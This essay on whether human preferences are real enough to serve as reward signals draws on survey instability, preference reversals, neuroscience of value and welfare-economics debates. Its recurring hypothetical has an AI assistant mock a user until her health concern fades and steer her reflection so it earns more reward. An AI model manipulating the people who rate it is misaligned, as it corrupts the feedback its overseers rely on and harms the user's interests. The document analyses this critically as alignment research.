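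So the argument depends on behaviour being the only possible evidence, which the theorem doesn't show. The theorem takes the person's policy as its data and doesn't consider evidence from inside the brain. There may be other reasons to doubt that values are real. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* argues that people's minds construct their preferences from memories, social context and identity, and that these preferences are not causes that exist before social life. That is a claim about how the mind works, so evidence from inside the brain could count for or against it.

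### Brain data and reflection as second instruments

A second instrument for values would have to respond to the same quantity as the ratings but not to whatever distorted them, just as the thermometer placed away from the lamp isn't warmed by it.

Suppose neuroscientists find a signal in Leo's brain that rises when he sees cake. To read it as a measure of value, they need a bridging assumption that it tracks value, since it might track attention or habit instead. They could calibrate the signal in cases where the answer seems obvious, such as giving him water when he is very thirsty. They could also change the signal for cake and watch his choices. This comes close to feeding Leo's planner a known reward function, which nobody can do just by observing behaviour. If his choices followed the signal, this would be strong evidence against a planner that ignores rewards.

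Finding a signal that Leo's behaviour follows would not be enough to rule out that he pursues what he hates, because one could call the signal "hatred" and say that the rest of his brain works against him. To rule this out, we have to assume that a person wants what such a mechanism generally leads them to pursue, a form of what philosophers call charity in interpretation. The assumption is hard to doubt in Leo's case but less clear for Olds's rats. Their behaviour also followed the signal, but one could reasonably wonder whether they valued the current or were merely driven to get more of it.

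It would be easier to ask Leo on a quiet afternoon, with no cake in sight, what he really wants for lunch. His considered answer is still behaviour, and the theorem already covers it because his policy includes everything he would say in every situation. An observer who gives that answer priority over his order at noon needs the bridging assumption that reflection reveals what he values and doesn't just produce a new opinion. Armstrong and Mindermann mention reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting one's principles and judgements until they fit together, as one of several proposals that remain underdefined and disputed.

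A scan or a quiet conversation might reveal a change that affected only Ana's ratings. If she had started giving 9s to please the assistant, either could show that she still worried about her health. But the six months of mockery changed the worry itself, so the results of both would match the 9.

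## Whether people hold a preference before they are asked

Comparing human feedback to a sensor reading assumes that the preference exists before anyone asks about it. Nobody can observe directly whether a rater had a preference before she was asked, but psychologists and political scientists have tested the idea indirectly. They ask the same person the same question twice, or ask it in two ways that ought to give the same answer. If the person already had a settled preference, her answers should agree apart from some noise.

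### Opinions that do not last

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed coins. If people were gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should agree less than answers two years apart. But on one question, whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, answers agreed about equally well over both intervals. Converse concluded that a small group had a firm opinion on that question and that everyone else answered more or less at random.

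A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes greatly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

Thirteen in 20 people would give the same answer in two interviews if six had a firm opinion and the other 14 tossed a coin, since half of the coin-tossers would repeat their answer by chance. The same number would do so if each of the 20 leaned towards one answer and gave it 77% of the time. With yes-or-no answers, a third interview wouldn't help distinguish the two cases, because 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times in either case. A fourth would help only slightly, since 39% would give four identical answers in the first case and 36% in the second.

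Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions had caused much of the instability in people's answers. After correcting for unreliable questions, he found that people's views were far more stable than their answers. But his correction treats each answer as a true score plus an error, and someone who answers by tossing a coin has a perfectly stable true score of one half. High stability after the correction therefore doesn't show that everyone had an opinion.

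### Choosing, pricing and anchoring

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about pairs of bets like these:

- **The safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **The long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet and the long shot are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People first chose between the bets in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of 173 people, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

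A likely explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds. People may still have a settled preference that either pricing or choosing distorts, but we would need a reason to trust one over the other. A developer who collects comparisons from some raters and scores out of 10 from others could face the same problem, since the two sets of data might favour different answers.

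Slovic came to think that people often have no ready-made ranking to consult, and that they form a "constructed preference" when asked, from whatever the question makes salient. One example is the experiment with social security numbers that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 students six products and had them write the last two digits of their number beside each one as a price. The students said whether they would pay that price, then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of the students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

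Their offers were otherwise consistent, and almost everyone valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. In a later experiment, people said how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

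The anchor changed the size of the gap between students' offers for the keyboard and the trackball, but not the order. Students with the lowest digits offered about $7 more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and those with the highest offered about $29 more. The Bradley–Terry formula is supposed to recover the size of that gap. If the anchor had shifted both offers equally, like a thermometer whose zero is in the wrong place, it would have done no harm to a reward model, which has no fixed zero.

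### Preferences that only seem to change

Evidence that preferences change can also make them look less stable than they are. In an experimental design used widely since the 1950s, people rate some objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls. Psychologists took this to show that choosing something makes us like it more.

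In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved that the same pattern can arise when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's steady opinion of two posters is 6 for the first and 4 for the second, but on the day of the first rating she happens to give both a 5. The experimenter asks her to choose between these two because their ratings are equal, and she chooses the first, which she has liked more all along. She then rates them 6 and 4. Her choice did not cause this two-point gap, but the experimenter could infer from it which way her first ratings were wrong.

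Chen and Risen tested this by having people rate everything twice before choosing. Their ratings of the chosen and rejected options also moved apart, although the choice came too late to affect them. Researchers therefore have to subtract this artefact before concluding that choosing changed people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* reviews the later research and reports that some real change remains, mostly where people's first preferences were weak or uncertain.

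Choice blindness experiments avoid the artefact. The experimenter lets someone choose between two faces, secretly hands them the one they rejected, and asks why they chose it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a study in which people who had accepted such a swap tended to favour that face in later choices. A steady preference would have led them to favour the face they had originally chosen.

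Wu tried the same trick on 50 paid online annotators. Each picked the better of two chatbot replies 20 times, and four times the next page presented the rejected reply as the one they had picked. In 91% of the 200 swaps, the annotator explained the choice without objecting. One annotator picked an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate". The 91% would include any annotators who noticed the swap but said nothing, or who had forgotten the other reply, since the second page showed only one. Some also gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The result is good evidence that annotators are only weakly attached to these choices, but they may still have had reasons when they made them.

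### The same rater, twice

Most feedback datasets can't show this kind of instability, because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that can. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies on a scale that ran up to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

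Neither percentage is reliable. The PRISM figure looks too low. An appendix to the same paper applies the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs and finds that 54.9% are inconsistent, which fits better with the paper's other finding that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. The PluriHarms figure is too high. It rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is worse than the other, for instance because it asks for more graphic cruelty to a cat. By the appendix's classification, in 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, people correctly rated the worse prompt higher.

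The three remaining pairs are a fairer test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent requests. In these pairs, 16.7% of the differences were larger than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. It's hard to see how a stable view of nuclear sabotage could produce both ratings.

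The cleanest cases come from PRISM, where 44 times someone gave ratings at least 15 points apart to an identical reply from the same chatbot to an identical prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
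| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 |

A neutral reply can look balanced or evasive, so its rating may depend on which occurs to the rater first. Some argue that nobody has a view about "Hi there! How can I help you today?" that could justify rating it both 10 and 100.

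They classed all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they thought no one could have a real preference about small talk, so the table can't be evidence for that view. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could look identical in the data. They also selected only cases with large differences, so 25 in 44 can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. And PRISM showed people several replies at once in the opening round of a conversation. The same greeting might have been rated 100 beside a bad reply and 50 beside a better one, in which case the rater was sensibly comparing replies.

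Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. They then drew five raters at a time and took the majority view. Their appendix reports reversals for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when all five raters come from the more consistent half, and for 11 (7.3%) when all five come from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two figures, in which case leaving out the more inconsistent raters reverses the verdict for about 11% of prompts.

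Ratings in this dataset are also easily swayed. Li and colleagues deliberately took 64% of the prompts from the middle of the range, where people disagree most. They wrote prompts of every degree of harm, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. The "consistent" raters scored prompts about 13 points higher on average. They may have had firmer views, or they may have rated anything that mentioned children as harmful and paid less attention to what the prompt asked for.

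### A weak preference, or several

Suppose a rater picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts. One can say that she has a weak but real preference for A, and that her tendency to pick it three times in four was a fact about her before anyone asked. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to describe a constructed preference, and that developers can defend training on it. But they worry that the same 75% rate could have different causes. She might be weighing real considerations differently on different days, or she might be picking whichever answer comes first in a dataset where A comes first three times in four.

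Even when the considerations are real, a single score may describe none of her states. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the general formula for a rater whose scores depend on her condition: the reward model sees only the average of the choice probabilities across conditions. Say that when she is rested, she values a detailed answer 2 points above a short one, and when she is tired she values it 1 point below. She picks the detailed answer with probability 0.881 when rested and 0.269 when tired. If half of her labels come from each state, the reward model has to fit

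½ × 0.881 + ½ × 0.269 = 0.575 = sigmoid(0.30).

It therefore learns a gap of 0.30, which doesn't match her gap in either state and is smaller than the average of the two, 0.5. The sigmoid flattens large gaps, so her strong preference when rested counts for less than its size would suggest. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of 0.30 more precise.

The fitted score can reverse the order that the average gives. If she prefers the detailed answer by 5 points on 40% of occasions and the short one by 2 points on the other 60%, her average gap is 0.8 in favour of the detailed answer. But she picks the detailed answer only 47% of the time, so the fitted gap is −0.12 and the reward model ranks the short answer higher. Neither order is obviously the one she really holds. A system given her state as an input could learn both gaps separately, but someone would have to decide which state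 it should serve.

Developers may not notice that labels contain such mixtures. Wu swapped a random 10% of the labels in a large feedback dataset and trained reward models on the result. The smaller of two models became only 0.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting people's choices, although the gaps between its scores had already begun to shrink.

### Whether the brain stores values

Many neuroscientists believe that the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, keeps something like a record of what each thing is worth to us. Such a record would exist before anyone asked us a question. Hayden and Niv (2021) disagree in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. By a value they mean a single number for how much an item is worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on what else is on offer. They accept that the brain can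 work out such numbers when it has to, but doubt that it usually does.

An animal can learn to choose well without learning how much each option is worth. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some learning methods strengthen whichever action turned out better than expected, and may end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always presses the third lever, which is the best it can do, but the fact that the fourth lever was just as good, or that the second was better than the first, can't be recovered from the weights.

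Hayden and Niv cite an experiment in which people seem to have learned in this way. Participants learned which of two options more often led to a gain and, separately, which of two others less often led to a loss. Later they had to choose between the worse option from the gain pair and the better option from the loss pair. They tended to choose the one from the loss pair, apparently because they had got used to choosing it.

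Recordings from neurons are ambiguous too. In a 1999 study that helped start this line of research, neurons in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This response looks more like the result of comparing the two rewards than like a value used to compare them.

The other side has evidence from brain damage and from intervention, which is stronger than a correlation between brain activity and value. Knudsen and Wallis, in *Taking stock of value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex have trouble making decisions while their other mental abilities are spared. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments that causally link the values encoded in this region to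 choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, argue that the region also helps to compare those values.

Some evidence also supports a common scale of value. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review that casts doubt on such a scale, describes overlapping brain regions that respond to money, smells, tastes and attractive faces. It also describes a study in which activity in part of this area tracked how much money people would trade for seeing an attractive face.

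Other findings don't clearly support either side. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, note that animals without an orbitofrontal cortex can still make simple choices between things they have already experienced. According to Miller, Botvinick and Brody, in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, the value signals in this region affect what a rodent learns rather than what it picks.

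Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether neurons encode value. If one picture signals 0.1 ml of juice and a second signals another 0.1 ml, neurons that encode value should respond to the two together as they do to a single picture that signals 0.2 ml, even if the animal has never seen the combination before. They knew of no one who had tried this.

The stimulation experiments strongly suggest that something in the brain works as a value. But a monkey that has tasted two juices hundreds of times is the kind of chooser most likely to have a stored value for each. A rater reading two new answers can't have a stored value for either, and can at most work one out from general concerns. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, describe the orbitofrontal cortex as a "value-making" network. If the brain makes values on demand, that would fit the theory of constructed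 preference quite well.

Hayden and Niv also argue that showing a neuron tracks value, and not merely preference, requires a case where a person's preference has changed but the value hasn't. Researchers infer value from preferences, so they have no independent way of knowing that they have found such a case. The same problem applies to tampering, because someone who scanned the brain of a flattered rater would have no independent way of knowing whether the flattery had changed the value or only the preference.

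### Judgements that hold steady

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of features and patients shuffled, and 404 people completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

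Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features split evenly. People who took more features into account were less consistent than people who relied on a few. Some participants simplified their rule as the sessions went on, perhaps from reflection or boredom. The 404 participants had passed every attention check and kept coming back, so less careful raters would probably be less consistent.

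Other evidence supports this. In PluriHarms, 89% of people gave nearly equal ratings to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but only 58% did so for the two reactor prompts. Converse found that people's party allegiance lasted much longer than their views on particular policies. Ariely's students could rank a keyboard above a trackball whatever their social security number, but they couldn't put a steady price on either. People seem to keep long-standing commitments and judgements where nearly everything favours one side. They are much less reliable about exact numbers, things they have no reason to care about, and hard trade-offs, which include many of the questions on which developers most want guidance.

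An answer can pass a stability test even if the preference didn't exist before the question. Someone might construct the same answer every time because the same considerations always come to mind. That would be good enough for most purposes until a system learned to bring different considerations to mind. People can also answer consistently about the wrong thing. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, some annotators always take "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive. Ana's concern for her health would probably have passed a stability test before the assistant began its mockery, since it showed in her shopping and check-ups as well as her ratings. Her choice between a 5 and a 6 for the lasagne probably depended on the day.

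## Preferences corrected for error or idealised

Ratings that vary with the day or the wording may still have a true value behind them, if the variation comes from mistakes. On this proposal, a person really values what they would prefer if they made no errors. Economists have developed this idea in the most detail. They traditionally assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer, so they need another standard when people's choices contradict each other.

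### Cake at the front of the counter

Joe eats in a cafeteria that sells cake and fruit. He takes whichever is at the front of the counter, and each time he would pay a little extra for his choice. The food's position doesn't affect its taste or his health. The cafeteria's director wants to arrange the counter in the way that is best for Joe, but his choices show only that he wants whatever she has put at the front.

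Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use a cafeteria like this to argue for nudges, small changes in how options appear that steer people towards better choices. They want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Since Joe's judgement changes with the display, they appeal to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The analyst removes the effects of error from a person's choices and treats what is left as their true preferences.

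In some cases this is easy. Energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff when the tariffs are complicated. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers are making a mistake, because we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Ana's 9 for the lasagne with the false calorie count is a similar mistake.

Other cases have no such reference point. In a 1990 experiment, some students received a coffee mug and said how much money they would sell it for, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers, although both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash. Having just been handed a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether the sellers valued it too highly or the choosers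 valued it too little.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification rests on an assumption about the mind that nobody has justified. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economists use purification when someone's choices depend on things that don't matter to that person's interests, such as the position of the cake.
2. The purified preference has to express the person's own judgement. Otherwise the economist is simply deciding what is good for Joe.
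3. It must not depend on the context. If Joe's purified preference also followed the display, it couldn't help the director choose a display.
4. Joe must therefore be capable of some form of reasoning that would give him the same preference in every context if nothing interfered with it.
5. Psychology gives no reason to expect that people have this capacity.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden conclude that there is no general reason to believe in purified preferences. In their view, economists who purify preferences treat a person as a perfectly consistent chooser, an "inner rational agent", trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), a reply to Hausman, they add that no economist literally believes people are like this, but they object that the method works only if people are.

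The main evidence for the fifth premise comes from the psychology of attention. A prominent cake draws Joe's attention to how creamy it is, a prominent apple draws it to how healthy he could be, and he gives more weight to whatever he is attending to. This explains both choices equally well, and calling either an error adds nothing to the explanation. Nor can we assume that "System 2", the slow, reflective thinking that many psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking, would produce consistent preferences by itself, because it evolved later and seems to support the automatic kind. This is a difficulty for readers who may want to identify the inner agent with System 2.

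This evidence shows that psychologists don't need to assume an inner agent, but it doesn't rule out that people sometimes have a settled preference that a display overrides. If Joe walks in meaning to buy fruit and is angry with himself at the till, he may well have had such a preference. The argument is strongest against assuming one whenever choices conflict.

### Perfect reasoning in the cafeteria

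Sunstein and Thaler joke that traditional economists expect people to think like Einstein, remember as much as an IBM supercomputer and have the willpower of Gandhi. Infante and colleagues imagine someone called SuperReasoner, who has these abilities and also knows everything in every published source, but is otherwise just like Joe, including in his feelings. The question is whether SuperReasoner would still be more likely to take the cake if it were at the front.

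SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could instantly apply any formula that determined how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth to him, but there may be no such formula. His concerns may not settle whether the cake is better than the fruit, and he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front. He makes no mistake in reasoning if he follows that feeling, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

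If a rational person must have a preference (or be indifferent) between any two options, SuperReasoner would have to settle on a ranking and stick to it. His concerns don't determine one, so he would have to make it up. We might have no way to discover which ranking he would choose, and it would hardly be a preference that Joe already had.

The Allais paradox raises the same problem with numbers. In one version, people make two choices:

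- **First choice:** $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- **Second choice:** an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million.

Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Let u be the value to them of $500,000, v the value of $2.5 million, and 0 the value of nothing. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, weights each value by its probability. The first choice then implies that

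u > 0.1v + 0.89u, and so 0.11u > 0.1v,

while the second implies that 0.1v > 0.11u. One of the choices has to change, but the theory doesn't determine which. Leonard Savage, who developed a version of the theory, was himself drawn to both choices. He redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, thought again, and reversed the second. Someone else could have reflected just as carefully and reversed the first.

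In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed a statistical correction that could help, for example, a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers are inconsistent. The doctor first fits a model in which people respond to distorted probabilities, for instance treating the step from 99% to 100% as bigger than the step from 10% to 11%. The doctor then replaces the distorted probabilities with the real ones and works out what the patient would choose.

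This gives a definite answer, but Infante and colleagues doubt that it corrects an error. People who face the Allais choices know that the chance of getting nothing is 1%. They choose as if they had misjudged that probability, but this isn't evidence that they did. Infante and colleagues don't object if the doctor only wants to make untidy data fit a usable model, which they call regularisation. Similarly, an economist who maps unemployment may have to assign one home to a person who has two. One can also defend a reward model's score as regularisation.

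### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman agreed that there are no inner rational agents but denied that purification needs them. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. According to Hausman, these facts are enough to show that Joe would prefer the fruit if he weren't making a mistake.

Infante and colleagues answer by describing Joe more fully. He also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict about their resolutions. In the cafeteria, hungry and looking at a cake, he decides that this is a day for spontaneity. He regrets it later, when he is no longer hungry and is standing in front of a mirror. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might equally have regretted having to eat fruit. To treat the Joe at the mirror as the real one, we need a reason to trust his judgement there over his judgement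 in the cafeteria. We could ask Joe which of them represents his true self, but his answer might also depend on where we asked him.

I think Hausman is right about some people. If Joe regretted choosing the cake in every context, even while eating it, we could fairly call his choice a mistake. But the reply to Hausman works for the many people whose regrets vary with their situation as much as their choices do.

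Infante and colleagues treat rationality as procedural, looking for a process of reasoning that would produce the true preference. Thoma's *The precision fallacy* (2026) notes that Beck appeals instead to structural rationality. Structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, however they came about. On this view, Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones, and no hidden reasoner has to produce them.

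Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to take the cake. He could become coherent with a single change, either by intending to take the fruit instead or by no longer intending to stay healthy. Beck would break such ties with widely shared beliefs about welfare, such as the belief that health is usually good for people. That is sensible advice for a cafeteria director, but it means that what decides between the two changes no longer comes from Joe.

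Requiring coherence protects Ana even less from her assistant. The assistant's mockery removed the worry that conflicted with her enjoyment of lasagne, so her attitudes may fit together better than before, and the closest coherent version of Ana is now Ana as she is.

### Correcting a preference that was never precise

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, raises a dilemma for those who try to correct people's preferences for error. If the corrected preference is already in a person's mind, then whenever their choices conflict, at least one goes against their own better judgement. This is implausible, since people who make the Allais choices don't seem weak-willed. If the corrected preference is only one they would have in better conditions, it may have little to do with what they care about now. For example, someone who already knew all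 publicly available information might never want to read, but this doesn't show that reading is pointless for an ignorant person who loves books.

Thoma's solution is to start from what Joe wants in his food, such as taste and healthiness, and ask which option best serves these desires overall. A choice based on a false belief can then be a mistake by his own standards. But his desires may be too vague to rank every pair of options. Thoma therefore defends a method by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They discard choices based on clear mistakes, then count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. In Joe's case, this method ranks neither cake nor fruit above the other.

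In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma grants for the sake of argument that rational people must have complete and consistent preferences. Someone torn between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near the woods ought to settle on a ranking. But it doesn't follow that they already have one for an economist to find. An economist who supplies a ranking anyway may bring in their own values. Thoma suspects this happens when advocates of nudging assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier product.

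This seems to me the best assessment of purification. It keeps the ordinary idea that people make mistakes about what they want, and it explains why correcting those mistakes often does not settle the question.

### Four axioms that conflict

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, identify four axioms that economists use to get from choices to welfare. Applied to Joe, they are:

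- **Normative individualism.** What is better for Joe has to come from his choices. Cake can be better for him than fruit only if he would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if he would choose it in every context.
- **Behavioural context-independence.** Joe makes the same choice in every context.
- **Normative context-independence.** The same option is better for Joe in every context.
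- **Consumer sovereignty.** Whatever Joe chooses in a context is better for him in that context.

If Joe chooses cake wherever it is displayed, all four axioms can hold together. Normative individualism then implies that cake is better for him in every context, and he always chooses it. If the display changes his choice, behavioural context-independence is false. Consumer sovereignty then implies that cake is better for him on some days and fruit on others, which contradicts normative context-independence. An economist who wants to say whether cake or fruit is better for Joe must also give up consumer sovereignty, normative context-independence or both.

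| Approach | What counts as better for Joe | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Purification | What he would choose without errors | Behavioural context-independence and consumer sovereignty |
| Opportunity | Having more options, whatever he picks | Behavioural and normative context-independence |
| Experienced utility | Whatever gives him more pleasure and less pain | Both kinds of context-independence and consumer sovereignty |
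| Bernheim and Rangel's method | What he chooses consistently, leaving out clear mistakes | No axiom, but it gives no verdict where his choices conflict |

Purification may also break normative individualism, because the analyst decides which features of a choice are irrelevant and Joe might disagree.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from inconsistent choices might be impossible, which is a weaker claim than the impossibility result in their paper's subtitle. Purification can still work in particular cases, such as the electricity tariffs. A later version, *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023), describes the axioms as expressing values that welfare economists endorse. Choosing between the axioms is therefore a normative assumption, like the ones an observer needs to infer Leo's values from his lunches.

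### The advice of a fully informed self

Philosophers have proposed a more ambitious correction. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton argued that a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. For example, a dehydrated traveller may long for milk, though it would make him feel worse. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want his actual self to drink water.

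The informed self advises the actual person instead of choosing for itself. This avoids Thoma's problem about reading, because an all-knowing Ana would have no use for a cookbook but could still want the actual Ana to read one. The account also fits part of the comparison with a sensor, since water was better for the traveller before anyone asked him, and no advertisement for milk could change that. But the informed self doesn't exist, so its advice can't cause anyone's ratings. At most, the facts behind the advice, such as the state of the traveller's body, can affect what he comes to want.

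The account is harder to apply to whole ways of life. To compare a life in a secluded religious community with a life as a chef in Paris, Ana would have to know what each is like from the inside. But knowing little about the alternatives may be part of the secluded life, and she can't experience that while vividly remembering Paris. She could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But each life might teach her different standards, so that she found the community stifling as a chef and the chef's life empty as a member of the community. Remembering both lives wouldn't settle which judgment was right.

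David Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995 raised objections of this kind. Informed versions of the same person may disagree, and the order of the experiences may change the verdict. If Ana lived through a bankruptcy first, she might judge every later life by how secure it was. Rosati also doubted that the informed self would always have authority over the actual one, since so much experience could turn Ana into someone whose outlook she doesn't share and whose advice she has no reason to take.

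A defender could specify one order of experiences, but would need a reason for choosing it. A defender could instead count only the advice on which all the informed versions agree, but this would leave many questions open, as Bernheim and Rangel's method does. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) responds to several objections to theories in this family, including the one about inner rational agents. None of these objections affects the traveller's case, because all the informed versions of him would presumably recommend water.

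### When the assistant manages the correction

Suppose the assistant's developers notice the trouble with Ana's ratings and change its reward. The assistant now works out what Ana would want if she made no mistakes, and it gets a higher reward for meals she would like in that case. Whether this protects her depends on what the assistant can influence.

If Ana's only mistake is a false belief about calories, there is a fact about what she would prefer if she knew the true count, and the assistant can't change it. Anyone with the packet and a rough idea of what she cares about could expose a false report of that preference.

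The assistant has more room where Ana's concerns are vague. Suppose she would score three meals like this if she knew all the facts:

| Meal | Enjoyment | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Lasagne | 8 | 2 |
| Lentil curry | 4 | 7 |
| Fish and chips | 7 | 1 |

A meal's overall value is (1 − w) × enjoyment + w × health, where w is the weight Ana gives to health. Suppose her attitudes determine only that w lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4, lasagne scores 5.6 and the curry 5.2. At 0.6, lasagne scores 4.4 and the curry 5.8. An assistant that finds lasagne easier to plan can talk about flavour while Ana reflects, obtain a weight of 0.4 and announce that she really prefers lasagne. It has not lied, and there was no precise weight for it to misreport. But it could not use this method to rank fish and chips above lasagne, because lasagne scores one point higher whatever the weight.

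Mockery could change the range. If six months of it left Ana with a weight between 0 and 0.1, lasagne would beat the curry at every weight in that range. The correction would then clearly favour lasagne, even if a scrupulous outsider carried it out with perfect information. Vivid information about heart disease might revive her old concern, but neither purification nor Railton's account guarantees that it would. Both start from the person as they are, so an agent that changes the person can change the result.

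If the developers started the correction from Ana's original attitudes, they would again need a reason to rank those above her present ones. They could more easily stop the assistant from steering the correction itself. Several people could independently take Ana through the facts, in different orders and with different emphases. It would be hard for one presenter to produce a ranking that came out the same in every session. Ana would probably rank lasagne above fish and chips every time, but her ranking of lasagne and the curry would vary between sessions, and the assistant should then get no extra reward for either of those two.

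## Values as the best explanation of a person's reward signals or conduct

Scientists believe in many things they can't observe because those things best explain what they can observe. Geologists, for example, infer the structure of the Earth's core from earthquake waves. A person's values might be real in the same way. Ana's concern for her health would then be part of the best explanation of the evidence about her, and nobody would need to find an ideal chooser inside her or imagine her fully informed.

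### Reward signals as evidence about values

People sometimes discover that they were wrong about what they wanted, as when someone gets a job they had longed for and finds it dull. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, treat these as real discoveries about the person's values. They propose that the brain has beliefs about the person's values and revises those beliefs using reward signals, such as pleasure at a taste or disgust at a thought, as evidence.

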